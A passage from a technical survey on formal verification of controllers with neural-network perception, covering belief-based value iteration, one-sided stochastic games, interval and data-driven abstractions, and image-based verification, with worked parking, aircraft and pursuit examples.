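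Limited perception does not always reduce the value a player can secure. In the line example, tossing a fair coin is optimal at every position, so player 1 can secure the full value even without any percepts.

### What an agent can infer from its history

An agent can recover some of the missing information from its past actions and percepts. Its *belief* is a probability distribution over the environment states that fit what it has seen. After each step, the agent updates its belief by Bayes' rule. The update is simple here because the network always gives the same percept in the same situation. The agent moves every possible state forward according to its action, discards the states where the network would have given a different percept, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

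In the parking example with the rounding classifier, suppose red's x-coordinate is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 2, and red moves right by 0.5. If the percept still shows red in the second column, red is now between 1.5 and 2, and if it shows the third column, red is between 2 and 2.5. Further moves cannot narrow these ranges, but with this classifier red's exact position within a half-unit square does not affect the value.

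Yan, Santos and colleagues (2023), in *Point-Based Value Iteration for POMDPs with Neural Perception Mechanisms*, work out the theory for a single agent without an opponent. POMDP stands for "partially observable Markov decision process", the standard model for one decision maker with incomplete information. In their neuro-symbolic version, the agent sees its own local state and percept, and chance determines everything else that is uncertain. With discounted rewards, the agent loses nothing by basing its choices on the current belief instead of the whole history. (Without discounting, no algorithm can solve these problems in general, even with finitely many states.)

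We can therefore treat the belief as the state of a new, fully observed problem. But finitely many numbers cannot describe a distribution over a continuum, so it is not practical to divide the space of beliefs into regions as we did with positions.

### Storing plans instead of values

The solution is to store what a plan earns from each environment state. Add a third action to the first example: "look" leaves the position unchanged and switches the agent to a more accurate network, whose percept reveals the half. The agent then makes the right move one step later, which is worth 0.6 × 600 = 360. The three plans earn:

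| Plan | Left half | Right half |
|---|---|---|
| up | 600 | −600 |
| down | −600 | 600 |
| look, then make the right move | 360 | 360 |

If the agent is in the left half with probability p, the plans are worth 1200p − 600, 600 − 1200p and 360. The value of the belief is the largest of these numbers. Looking is best when p is between 0.2 and 0.8, and otherwise the agent should move at once.

Each row of the table is a piecewise constant function of the environment state, called an *α-function*. With a finite set Γ of such functions, the value of a belief b in agent state s is

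V(s, b) = max over α in Γ of ∫ α(s, e) b(e) de.

The integral is the plan's average reward over the possible environment states e. Yan and colleagues prove that a backup preserves this form of value function under conditions like those for the fully observed game.

The difficulty is that the number of plans can grow very quickly. A new plan consists of one action, plus a follow-up plan for each agent state the agent might observe next. With |A| actions and |S| agent states, one backup can turn |Γ| functions into |A| × |Γ|^|S|. The single-vehicle parking model has five actions and 32 agent states (two target spots times 16 percepts). Starting from one function, the first backup gives five, and the second could give 5 × 5³², or about 10²³.

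### Searching from one starting belief

Most of these plans are irrelevant if the agent starts from a known belief. *Heuristic search value iteration* (HSVI), originally a method for finitely many states, therefore updates the value only at beliefs relevant to that starting belief. It keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value function. The lower bound starts as the value of repeating one action forever, and the upper bound starts as the value of earning the highest possible reward at every step.

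Yan and colleagues adapt this method to neural percepts. Each search begins at the starting belief and repeats these steps:

1. Choose the action that looks best according to the upper bound. If the action is worse than it looks, later updates will lower the upper bound and the search will turn to other actions.
2. Among the agent states that could follow, choose the one where the gap between the bounds matters most, taking its probability into account.
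3. Update the belief and continue from there, unless the gap is small enough.

After t steps, a gap of up to ε/βᵗ between the bounds is small enough, because discounting reduces it to at most ε at the start. For the parking model without obstacles, with β = 0.8, ε = 0.001 and values between 0 and 5000, no search needs to go beyond 70 steps. The program updates both bounds at each belief as it searches forward and again as it returns.

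Each update of the lower bound adds one α-function. The program picks the best action for the current belief and the best stored follow-up plan for each agent state that could come next. It then computes the value of this new plan from every environment state, one region at a time. It moves each region forward to find which borders of percepts and follow-up plans the region meets, then pulls those borders back as in value iteration. Where the belief has no weight, the program assigns the lowest possible value.

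The program stores the upper bound as a list of beliefs, each with a number. The value function is convex in the belief, because an agent never loses by learning more. A weighted average of the listed numbers is therefore an upper bound on the value at the same weighted average of the beliefs. For other beliefs, the program adds a penalty that grows with the distance to such an average.

The search ends after finitely many steps, with a gap of at most ε between the upper and lower bounds at the starting belief. A one-step lookahead strategy based on the lower bound is then at most ε worse than the best possible strategy.

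### Parking and collision avoidance with limited sight

In the parking experiments, a single vehicle moves in steps of length 1 and earns a reward of 1000 for each step at which its network perceives it to be in the cell of its parking spot. The network for the 4 by 4 square has 14 hidden units and divides the square into 62 polygons, each with one of 16 labels. This network is trained and has irregular borders, unlike the rounding classifier in the fully observed experiment.

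The second experiment uses a one-pilot version of the aircraft model, with nine networks of 16 hidden units. The pilot sees only the advisories, and the other aircraft climbs at a constant 30 feet per second. The penalty is 1000 per step for being within 100 feet vertically in the last second before the aircraft lose their horizontal separation.

The starting belief was either a few points or a uniform distribution over one region:

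| Model | Starting belief | Time | Regions stored | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| parking, 4 by 4 | 5 points | 36 s | 42,224 | 2047.9989 | 2048 |
| parking, 4 by 4 | 1 region | 99 s | 36,467 | 2047.9992 | 2048 |
| parking, 8 by 8, 4 obstacles | 3 points | 1,820 s | 1,410,799 | 343.5969 | 343.5974 |
| parking, 8 by 8, 4 obstacles | 1 region | 2,075 s | 550,685 | 343.5964 | 343.5974 |
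| aircraft, 3 actions | 5 points | 476 s | 278,447 | −1.24 | 0 |
| aircraft, 3 actions | 1 region | 995 s | 22,919 | −0.07 | 0 |
| aircraft, 15 actions | 1 region | 2,419 s | 21,102 | −0.61 | 0 |

In the parking example, with β = 0.8, staying in the spot forever is worth 5000 from the moment of arrival. The value 2048 is 5000 × 0.8⁴, so the vehicle arrives after four moves. On the larger map, the value 343.597 is 5000 × 0.8¹², so it arrives after twelve.

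The penalty for hitting an obstacle depends on the true position, and the size of the penalty determines whether the strategy is safe. In the 4 by 4 square with one obstacle, a penalty of 1000 produced a strategy that may drive through the obstacle, because later rewards make up for the loss. With a penalty of 5000, all the simulated paths avoided the obstacle.

The aircraft bounds are looser. Yan and colleagues give the accuracy as 0.1, but seven of the eight gaps they report are larger. By the crash bound from the previous section, an expected cost of 1.24 with β = 0.75 means that the probability of a collision is at most 2.2% within ten steps and at most 39% within twenty. With 15 available actions, the computed strategies followed at most a third of the advisories. This low rate doesn't show that the advisories are bad, since many strategies are equally good and each advisory suggests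 only three of the 15 actions.

Yan and colleagues also compared their method with SARSOP, a fast solver for POMDPs with finitely many states. Because SARSOP can't handle continuous states, they gave it a finite model containing every position that the vehicle in the 4 by 4 example could reach from its starting points within four or six moves. They then shifted the starting points slightly, as a measurement error might. For each shifted point, they used SARSOP's value at the closest position in the model, whereas their own method assigns a value to the whole region around each visited point. SARSOP was faster. For small shifts, their method's lower bounds were at least as high as SARSOP's, and SARSOP's bounds depended heavily on the number of moves in the finite model. Six moves are enough to reach every possible position in this example, but the four-move model can miss positions where the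 vehicle earns rewards.

Both methods gave valid lower bounds in this test, but using the value of the closest position is unsafe in general because a border between percepts may lie between the two points.

### An opponent who sees everything

If the agent has an opponent who is also uncertain about the state, the agent's best action depends on more than its own belief about the state. It also depends on what the opponent will do, which depends on what the opponent believes, including what it believes about the agent's belief, and so on without end.

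Yan and colleagues' one-sided games avoid this regress by giving the opponent full information. Player 1 sees only its own local state, percept and actions. Player 2 also sees the environment state and both players' actions, so it can reconstruct player 1's belief. The analysis therefore has to track only that one belief.

A real opponent with less information has fewer strategies, so player 1 can secure at least as much against it.

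At each belief, the players face a one-step game. Player 1 must choose one mix of actions for all the states it considers possible, whereas player 2 can choose a different action in each of them. Suppose the belief consists of n points with probabilities κ₁ to κₙ. If vᵢ is what player 1's mix secures when the true state is point i, player 1 maximises

κ₁v₁ + κ₂v₂ + … + κₙvₙ.

This is again a linear program, with one inequality for each combination of a point and one of player 2's actions.

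The algorithm is otherwise similar to the one for a single agent. For every ε > 0, it ends with a gap of at most ε at the starting belief, though the theorem gives no bound on how long this takes. Yan and colleagues consider only games that have a value, meaning that the lower and upper values are equal. The two can differ when a game has uncountably many states and partial information.

For beliefs with finitely many points, one can prove that the game has a value instead of assuming it. Each joint action has finitely many outcomes, so if play stops after n steps, the game is a finite tree in which both players remember their own past actions and observations. The minimax theorem covers such games, so the shortened game has a value. If no reward exceeds R in absolute value, the missing steps can change the total by at most βⁿR/(1−β). The lower and upper values of the full game therefore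 differ by at most twice this amount, which tends to 0 as n grows, so they are equal. The assumption is needed only for beliefs spread over a continuum, which the implementation doesn't use.

### The pursuit and pedestrian runs

In the pursuit game, the pursuer perceives its own cell but never sees the evader. The pursuer can move in eight directions and the evader in four. The pursuer's network has 14 hidden units, and its preimages consist of 48 polytopes in the precise version and 50 in the coarse one. In the pedestrian model, the vehicle has 11 possible speeds and three accelerations, and the pedestrian can cross or turn back. Yan and colleagues stopped most runs after two hours:

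| Game | Starting points | β | Minutes | α-functions | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pursuit, precise network | 1 | 0.7 | 15 | 184 | 5.07 | 9.18 |
| pursuit, precise network | 1 | 0.7 | 120 | 515 | 5.28 | 6.63 |
| pursuit, precise network | 2 | 0.7 | 120 | 413 | 4.53 | 11.57 |
| pursuit, precise network | 1 | 0.9 | 120 | 331 | 22.39 | 58.91 |
| pursuit, coarse network | 1 | 0.99 | 3 | 5 | 34.97 | 35.97 |
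| pursuit, two pursuers | 1 | 0.7 | 120 | 509 | 14.13 | 39.94 |
| pedestrian | 1 | 0.7 | 120 | 1,928 | 620.54 | 666.67 |
| pedestrian | 2 | 0.7 | 120 | 2,783 | 526.34 | 666.67 |

Only the run with the coarse network finished. The pursuer's available moves depend on the cell it perceives itself to be in. In one simulation, it was in one cell but perceived itself to be in another, a corner cell where it could not move left or down. Such errors kept the pursuer away from parts of the map, so the evader could hide there, and the algorithm had fewer regions to process.

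The coarse network's value is higher only because its discount factor is closer to 1. Multiplying a value by 1−β gives a weighted average reward per step, which is at most 0.36 for the coarse network and at least 2.24 for the precise one at β = 0.9. Each capture earns 100, so the coarse network averages at most about one capture in 280 steps and the precise one at least one in 45. This comparison is rough because the two runs weight early and late captures differently.

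With the precise network, two hours were not enough to close the gap, even though the game that these runs explore is small. All moves have length 1 on a 3 by 3 square, so each player can normally reach only nine positions from a given starting point, which gives 81 combinations for one pursuer and the evader. The linear programs grow with every α-function and every listed belief, and the polytope operations take a lot of computation. Partial information makes games slow to solve even without these operations. Yan and colleagues mention that earlier experiments with a solver for finite one-sided games used a time limit of ten hours.

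The pedestrian bounds seem to count 200 for every step without a crash, instead of −200 for a crash, since 200/(1−0.7) = 666.67. The upper bound therefore shows only that the vehicle might avoid every crash. For two starting points, the lower bound is about 140.3 below this maximum. A guaranteed crash at the next step would lower the total by 0.7 × 200 = 140, so the lower bound doesn't rule out even that. In simulations, the vehicle stayed safe when its network detected early that the pedestrian would cross. From another starting point, the network detected this much later, and Yan and colleagues could not find a strategy that was always safe.

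### Computing each move during play

A complete strategy for such a game would have to specify what to do for every belief that might arise. In *HSVI-based Online Minimax Strategies for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, Yan, Santos and colleagues (2024) instead compute the bounds in advance and work out the moves during play by solving one linear program per player at each step.

Player 1 carries its belief and an α-function from step to step. The α-function gives the payoff that player 1 has committed to secure from each possible state. The linear program finds a mix of actions that meets this commitment at every point of the belief, and a new α-function for each action and agent state that may follow. Without this constraint, player 1 might pick a mix that is optimal on average over the belief but earns less than the committed payoff from some states.

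The guarantee holds at each point separately, so it survives even if the belief has the wrong probabilities, as long as the true state remains among the listed points. Player 1 can't update its belief correctly because it doesn't know player 2's strategy. To keep the true state on the list, it assumes that player 2 picks each of its actions with equal probability, so no possible successor is dropped. But the list, and the linear program with it, can become very long.

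Player 2 uses the upper bound and tracks what player 1 would believe if player 1 knew player 2's strategy. This belief may differ from player 1's actual belief, but tracking it is enough to ensure that player 1 gets no more than the upper bound. The strategy does not take full advantage of player 1's mistakes.

In the pursuit game with β = 0.7, the lower and upper bounds at the starting belief were 5.0699 and 6.0665. Each player's strategy is therefore within about 1 of optimal, a gap equal to almost a fifth of the lower bound.

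### What sampled beliefs do to the guarantee

When a belief has finitely many points, usually called *particles*, the integrals become sums. The convergence theorems hold exactly for such beliefs, but an agent that knows only its cell could be at any point in that cell. If the particles are sampled from the cell, the computed value is correct for the sample but may be wrong for the agent.

If the first example has no "look" action and three particles are drawn at random from the cell, all three land in the same half with probability ¼. The algorithm then computes a value of 600 for its plan, with no gap between its bounds, although the plan's true expected reward is 0. With ten particles, this happens only about 0.2% of the time. Adding particles only makes the error less likely, and they can all miss a small region, just as random tests can. During play, the network may also output a percept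 that no particle could have produced, and the belief update then fails because it would divide by zero.

The α-functions avoid this problem. Each one gives, for every state, a reward that its plan secures from that state, even if no particle was there. We can therefore use particles to find good plans, then integrate their α-functions over the agent's real, continuous starting distribution. The largest result is a valid lower bound. In the three-particle example, the plan "up" has the values 600 and −600 on the two halves, and averaging them gives the correct answer, 0. The agent can achieve the bound without tracking a belief by following the plan, which specifies an action and a follow-up plan for each agent state that it may observe. The same method works in the one-sided game, where plans also include random choices.

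The upper bound has no such extension. Its penalty depends on how much two distributions overlap. If two beliefs share no particles, the penalty is therefore the full range of possible values, even if all their particles are almost in the same place.

Representing beliefs as uniform distributions over regions avoids sampling. When Yan and colleagues shifted the starting points in the single-agent experiments, region-based runs always gave lower bounds at least as high as those from particle-based runs. But the method requires every move to map a region to another region. An emergency stop that sets all speeds to 0 maps a region onto a line, which has no area, so a uniform density no longer exists. The upper bound for a belief with several overlapping regions also relies on an approximation that is valid only under an extra condition. The implementation for one-sided games uses only particles.

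If the requirement is never to enter an unsafe state, probabilities may be unnecessary. In *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) construct a controller's memory first and then its strategy. The memory has a finite symbolic description even if it can take infinitely many values, and these values don't have to represent exact beliefs. The method handles infinitely many states and actions, but it determines whether the controller can stay safe, not how much reward it can obtain.

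### When neither side sees everything

If both players observe the state only partially, each again has to form beliefs about the other's beliefs, and so on without end. Recent work avoids this regress by taking the viewpoint of a planner who knows both players' strategies but receives no observations. The planner can compute an *occupancy state*, a joint probability distribution over the hidden state and both players' histories.

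Neither player can compute the occupancy state, because it depends on the other player's strategy, so earlier methods needed extra steps to turn the planner's solution into usable strategies. In *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs* (partially observable stochastic games), Escudie, Sabatelli and colleagues (2025) solve this by letting each player track the set of all occupancy states that fit its own past choices. They prove that the resulting game has the same value, equilibria and information as the original.

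A backup in this new game still takes a lot of computation. Each row or column is a complete rule that assigns a mix of actions to every possible history, and the number of such rules grows exponentially. *An ε-Optimal Sequential Approach for Solving zs-POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye, 2026) splits the backup into two steps. The planner first fixes player 1's rule and then looks for player 2's best reply, which separates into an independent choice for each of player 2's histories. The actual players still move simultaneously. Each step is a linear program, and the computation needed for a backup falls from exponential to polynomial.

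Both methods require finitely many states and a fixed number of steps, and the number of histories grows quickly. In the parking example, with up to five actions and 256 percepts, a vehicle has up to 1,280 possible histories after one step and about 1.6 million after two.

For continuous states, *Forward-Backward Dynamic Programming for LQG Dynamic Games with Partial and Asymmetric Information* (2026) covers games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. It stops the regress by limiting the size of each player's memory, so its strategies are equilibria among players with that limit. These games have no classifier that divides the state space into labelled regions.

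Yan and colleagues name two-sided games with neural percepts as future work, starting with special cases such as observations that both players share. Until then, two one-sided games can bound what player 1 can secure. Giving only player 2 full information yields a lower bound, and giving it only to player 1 yields an upper bound. The bounds can be far apart, as in the first example without the "look" action, where they are 0 and 600.

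## Noise and unknown dynamics: finite models with error bounds

All the methods so far assume that each joint action has finitely many possible outcomes. But wind and tyre slip produce a continuum of outcomes, and engineers may not know how the vehicle moves. In these cases a finite model can still give guaranteed bounds on the value, but no longer the exact value.

### One backup under normal noise

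Let the state be a real number x, and give each player only one action. The next state is x + w, where w is standard normal noise. The reward r(x) is 1 if x is above 0 and 0 otherwise, and β = 0.6.

Starting from zero, the first sweep of value iteration gives the reward itself, which has two regions. The second sweep needs the probability that x + w is above 0. This is the probability that w is above −x, which equals Φ(x), the normal distribution function. So

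V²(x) = r(x) + 0.6·Φ(x).

Φ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and has a different value at every x, so no finite partition can represent V² exactly. A function that takes only N values differs from Φ by at least 1/(2N) somewhere. The earlier proof of closure fails because every state can now reach both regions, with probabilities that depend on the state.

The game still has a value because averaging over the noise keeps functions bounded and measurable, and the backup is still a contraction. In this example, symmetry gives the value at the border. Replacing x by −x swaps rewards of 1 and 0, so V*(x) + V*(−x) = 2.5 for every x other than 0. The average of V* after one step from 0 is therefore 1.25, so V*(0) = 0.6 × 1.25 = 0.75. Just above 0, the value is 1.75. These two values will serve as a check on the approximations.

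### Replacing the noise by finitely many outcomes

Suppose we replace w by −1 or 1, each with probability one half. The exact method works again, but on a different system. From x = −1, the real vehicle lands above 0 with probability 16%, while in the replaced system this probability is 0. If positions above 0 were crashes, we could correctly prove that the replaced system cannot crash in the next step, even though the real vehicle can.

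With one coordinate and noise that is added to the next position, we can bound the error. Let K be the largest difference between the distribution functions of the real and the replaced noise. Let J be the total size of the jumps in the computed value function V. Replacing the noise changes the expected value of V after a step by at most J·K. If one more sweep of the replaced game changes V by at most d, then V differs from the true value by at most

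(d + βJK)/(1 − β).

Rounding the noise to the nearest multiple of 0.1 gives K ≈ 0.02. In the example, J is at most 2.5, so the error is at most about 0.075 after enough sweeps. This rounding also keeps all cuts on one grid. With 100 equally likely outcomes at irregular positions, V³ would already have about 5,000 cuts.

This bound is hard to extend to several coordinates, where value functions jump along whole surfaces. The usual alternative multiplies the average distance the outcomes have moved by the steepest slope of V, but V has no finite slope at a jump.

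### Cells with probability bounds

Interval abstraction keeps the system's real noise but replaces exact transition probabilities with bounds. We divide the space into fixed cells. For each starting cell, action and target cell, we then compute lower and upper bounds on the probability of moving to the target cell that hold from every point in the starting cell. With a single agent, the result is an *interval Markov decision process*, in which an imaginary player called *nature* picks any probabilities within the bounds at each step. The solution is a lower bound on the true value if nature works against the agent, and an upper bound if nature helps.

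For the noisy example, take the two cells x ≤ 0 and x > 0:

| Starting cell | Probability of moving to x > 0 | Lower value | Upper value | True values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 0 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 1.07 | 0 to 0.75 |
| x > 0 | 0.5 to 1 | 1.43 | 2.5 | 1.75 to 2.5 |

The lower value of the left cell is 0 because nature can keep the state there forever. The lower value v of the right cell satisfies v = 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 × v, so v = 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43. This value is too low because nature can use a staying probability of 0.5 at every step, as if the state returned to the border each time, but the probability is close to 0.5 only near the border.

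With more cells, finding the worst-case transition probabilities only requires sorting the target cells by value. Each cell first gets its lower bound. The remaining probability then goes to the cells in order, starting with the lowest-valued, filling each to its upper bound until none is left.

Smaller cells help, especially when the dynamics include continuous noise. Under standard normal noise, moving the starting point by h changes the probability of landing in any given set by at most 0.4h, so all points in a small cell have nearly the same transition probabilities. Without noise, two neighbouring points can move into different cells however small the cells are, so their probabilities of entering a given cell can differ by 1.

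### Why finer cells can give worse bounds

*Formal Abstraction of General Stochastic Systems via Noise Partitioning* (2023) presents a way to compute the bounds by dividing the noise into cells too. For each noise cell, a program computes the set of all successors of the starting cell. The lower bound for a target is the total probability of the noise cells whose successor sets lie entirely inside it. The upper bound also counts noise cells whose successor sets only partly overlap it. This works for nonlinear motion and any known noise distribution, as long as the program can enclose the successor sets.

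Bounding the transition probability to each region separately loses information. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) shows this with an example in which the noise falls into one of five equally likely cells. Noise in one of these cells always moves the state into one of two particular regions, so the probabilities of reaching those regions must sum to at least 1/5. But each region's lower bound is 0, so an interval MDP allows both probabilities to be 0.

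The loss can be large enough to cancel the benefit of a finer partition. In the noisy example, cutting the state space at −1, 0 and 1 and the noise at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 leaves two cells above 0. From any point between 0 and 1, the next state is above 0 with probability at least 0.5, but the separate probability intervals for those two cells allow a total as low as 0.36.

Gracia and Lahijanian address this problem with a *set-valued* model. Each transition first draws a noise cell with its known probability, then moves to any one of the target cells that this noise cell can reach. The backup finds the lowest value among the targets for each noise cell and averages these minima over the noise cells, without solving a linear program.

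| Model | Lower bound for 0 < x ≤ 1 |
|---|---|
| two cells | 1.43 |
| four cells, separate intervals | 1.35 |
| four cells, set-valued | 1.53 |
| lowest true value | 1.75 |

Gracia and Lahijanian prove that, for the same division of states and noise, the set-valued model always gives tighter guarantees than separate intervals. Its guarantees are also at least as tight as those from adding intervals for groups of cells.

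### Adding an opponent

*Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) extends interval models to two players who choose actions simultaneously. The backup first solves nature's problem for each joint action, then solves the matrix game formed by the results.

Suppose the players' choices in the two-cell example shift the position by 1 before the noise acts, upwards if they differ and downwards if they match. The lowest probability of staying in the right cell is then 0.84 if the choices differ and 0.16 if they match. The left cell still has lower value 0, so the corresponding table entries are 1 + 0.505v and 1 + 0.095v. The table is symmetric, so its value is their average, 1 + 0.3v. Solving v = 1 + 0.3v again gives v = 1.43.

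This bound also holds against an opponent who knows the exact position. Player 1 needs to know only the current cell, because its strategy uses the same mix of actions throughout a cell. Nature may choose a different point of the cell for each joint action, which can lower the bound but does not invalidate it.

He and Parker prove that the value is the same whether nature fixes the probabilities before or after the players choose. They added their method to the model checker PRISM-games and tested it on existing finite games, replacing each uncertain probability with an interval around it. In zero-sum games, solving the interval version took at most about twice as long as solving the original, including on models with more than two million states. In one game, a radio user tries to send in at least half of the available slots despite a jammer. With intervals of ±0.01, the guaranteed probability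 of success fell from 0.84 to 0.80.

Computation takes much longer when agents have separate goals. For one game with two robots and 20,450 states, the time rose from 9 seconds to 48 minutes. An equilibrium must now hold for every choice of nature, and some games have no such equilibrium even if each choice on its own allows one.

These benchmarks were finite from the start, so they don't test how tight the intervals from a continuous game would be. He and Parker also require every possible transition to have a lower bound above 0. Models built from cells often violate this, as the two-cell example does. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, call models that meet the requirement *stable*. In an unstable model, nature can remove a transition, which changes the possible long-run behavior and calls for different algorithms.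 The requirement is unnecessary for discounted rewards, because the backup with nature's choice is still a contraction with factor β.

### Cells that a decision boundary cuts

A classifier's decision boundary can run through a cell, so that different points in the cell produce different percepts. For a lower bound, nature must be free to choose among these percepts, as player 2 was for approximate preimages. If player 1 is a fixed controller, the choice of percept also determines its action. The cell's bounds are then the smallest lower bound and the largest upper bound over the actions that its percepts can trigger.

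A cell that contains more than one percept can have a much lower guaranteed value. In the four-cell example, suppose the reward depends on a percept that changes at x = 0.3 instead of 0. The cell from 0 to 1 then contains both percepts, so its guaranteed reward is 0, and the cell's lower value in the set-valued model drops from 1.53 to 0.19. Splitting the cell at 0.3 lets the part above 0.3 keep its reward.

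We can therefore combine the two approaches by computing the network's polytopes exactly and dividing them further into small cells. Every percept is then certain, and only the transition probabilities need bounds. The program cuts along the network's borders only once, since it never pulls them back through the dynamics.

This assumes that the coordinates determine the percept. When the same coordinates can produce different percepts, the perception also needs probability bounds. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025), each model state pairs a cell for the true state with a cell for the estimated state. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) builds interval models of an automatic braking system that uses an object detector. Whether such bounds hold for real images has to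 be checked separately.

### Learning the bounds from data

When the system's dynamics are unknown, a program can estimate the bounds from observed steps. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, 2026) uses records of a state, an action and the next state. Each record describes only one point in a cell, so the paper also assumes known *Lipschitz constants*, which limit how much the next state can change when the current state or action changes.

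For each cell and action, the method works as follows:

1. Collect the records that start in the cell and use the action or one close to it.
2. Enlarge each observed next state to a box that contains the successors of all points of the cell under the same noise. The Lipschitz constants determine its size.
3. Count the boxes that lie inside each target and those that touch it.
4. Turn the counts into probability bounds with a standard confidence interval for proportions, strict enough for all the bounds to hold together with 95% confidence.

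The method is *factored*, meaning it treats each coordinate separately. If the noise in different coordinates is independent, the probability of reaching a cell is the product of one probability per coordinate. With n coordinates, κ intervals per coordinate and |A| actions, storing bounds for every pair of cells takes 2κ²ⁿ|A| numbers, while the factored method takes 2nκⁿ⁺¹|A|. A gust that pushes a vehicle diagonally may break this independence, but changing coordinates sometimes restores it.

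Nazeri and colleagues compared the two kinds of method on five tasks in which a single agent must reach a goal. Three of the systems had two coordinates. The two larger ones were a steered vehicle with a continuous heading, which the exact method cannot handle, and a robot with four coordinates. The table shows the guaranteed probability of success for these two:

| System | Records per cell and action | Bounds for pairs of cells | Factored bounds |
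|---|---|---|---|
| steered vehicle, 125,000 cells | 1,000 | 0.1% | 26.8% |
| steered vehicle, 125,000 cells | 5,000 | 56.3% | 76.0% |
| steered vehicle, 125,000 cells | 25,000 | 86.1% | 92.2% |
| robot, 810,000 cells | 1,000 | out of memory | 50.2% |
| robot, 810,000 cells | 25,000 | out of memory | 86.8% |

The main weakness is the amount of data required. The robot has nine actions, so 25,000 records for each cell and action come to about 182 billion observed steps, which is feasible in a simulator but not on a real vehicle. In a game, the program would need 25,000 records for each cell and joint action.

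The confidence intervals explain why so much data is necessary. If none of the 1,000 boxes for a cell of the steered vehicle touches a certain interval of one coordinate, the upper bound on the probability of landing there is still about 2.2% per step. With 25,000 records, it falls to about 0.1%. It never reaches 0, because not observing a transition doesn't prove that it's impossible. If the bounds allow a small probability of a crash at every step, no controller has a positive guarantee of staying safe forever.

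Stronger assumptions about the noise avoid this. Sağlam, Nazeri and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Data-Driven Policy Synthesis via Game Abstractions*, assume a known Lipschitz constant and known limits on the noise, but no noise distribution. Each record then narrows the range of possible next states with certainty. They look for states from which a controller can visit a goal infinitely often with probability 1. They prove that new data can only add to these states, so their program can update its earlier solution. In a two-dimensional robot example, updating with data from a new room took 12 to 19 seconds, while solving everything again took 79 to 173 seconds. The opponent in this game represents uncertainty about the robot's motion, so a second agent would need its own actions in the model.

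### Exact regions and cells compared

| | Exact regions | Cells with bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | finitely many outcomes | a known distribution, or enough data |
| Motion | piecewise linear and known | successor sets that a program can enclose, or known Lipschitz constants |
| Partition | may grow at every sweep | fixed before the first sweep |
| Percepts | certain in every region | uncertain in cells that a border cuts |
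| Result | exact values for any finite number of steps | lower and upper bounds |
| Effect of more sweeps | error tends to 0 | a gap between the bounds can remain |

*Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *sound* finite models from *complete* ones. A controller that works in a sound model also works in the real system, but failure to find one doesn't show that none exists unless the model is also complete. Interval models are only sound, so a poor lower bound may be due to either the agent or the partition, and the user has to check the upper bound to find out which.

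The exact method is worth trying first for a game with known piecewise linear motion and few random outcomes. Fixed cells become attractive when the exact method's partition grows too quickly, and they are usually necessary when the noise is continuous.

### How the number of cells grows

A grid with 100 intervals per coordinate has 10,000 cells in two dimensions and 100 million in four. Using cells of different shapes and sizes can reduce the number needed, but *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits* (Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer, 2025) proves that this reduction is limited.

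One paper treats a finite model as lossy compression. The cell that contains the starting state is the compressed message, and the set of all paths that the model allows from that cell is the reconstruction. The error for each starting state is the squared distance between the true path and the farthest path in that set, divided by the number of positions on the path. The paper averages this error over the starting states and derives a lower bound on the average for any partition with a given number of cells.

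For a fixed path length and n coordinates, halving the typical distance multiplies their bound on the number of cells by 2ⁿ, which is 16 for two vehicles in a plane (four coordinates). A uniform grid grows at the same rate, so a well-chosen partition can reduce the number of cells by a constant factor, but the number still grows exponentially with dimension.

One of their examples uses the same motion as the game of binary digits. For paths of l positions and suitable numbers of cells N, the smallest possible error is exactly

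7(4ˡ − 1)/(36·l·N²).

Keeping the error below 0.01 takes 64 cells for paths of five positions and about 1,500 for paths of ten. The general lower bound on the error is half the true minimum in this example, so it is fairly tight. For a nonlinear system with three coordinates, the error of uniform grids was about 100 times the bound. A partition that attained the bound could match such a grid with about a thousandth of the cells, but nobody knows whether one exists.

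The theorem concerns the average error in reproducing the paths of deterministic systems without players. Representing a game's value can take far fewer regions than reproducing its paths, as in the version of matching pennies whose value is 0 everywhere.

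## From coordinates to camera images: whether the perception model holds

Most of the guarantees so far assume that the environment state determines the percept. This is true by construction in the worked cases, because the network takes the state's coordinates as input, two numbers for the parking classifier and four for the aircraft advisories. A camera-based network takes an image instead. For example, TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway, takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers. The same position can look very different when the light or weather changes, so it can produce different percepts.

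In principle, a modeller could add the light and the weather to the environment state until it determined the image again, but nobody can write down the function from such a state to the pixels. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that no established method exists for modelling the range of images a system might encounter. Computing the network's preimages, even if it were feasible for inputs of this size, would only show which images receive a given label. Finding the positions that produce those images would still require the missing function.

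Researchers have tried to connect images to a finite model by generating the images, by measuring how often the network errs, and by bounding the size of its errors statistically.

### Replacing the camera with an image generator

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) trained a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. Their generator takes an aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error, plus two *latent variables*, which stand for everything else that varies in the image. It outputs an 8 by 16 pixel greyscale image, the input format of their taxiing controller. Feeding the generator's output into the controller gives a single network with four inputs, which existing verification tools can handle.

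They divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a tool bounded the steering angle over all states in the cell and all values of the latent variables. The program then computed which cells the aircraft could reach next. From anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, the aircraft reached a small region around the centre within 16 seconds and stayed there.

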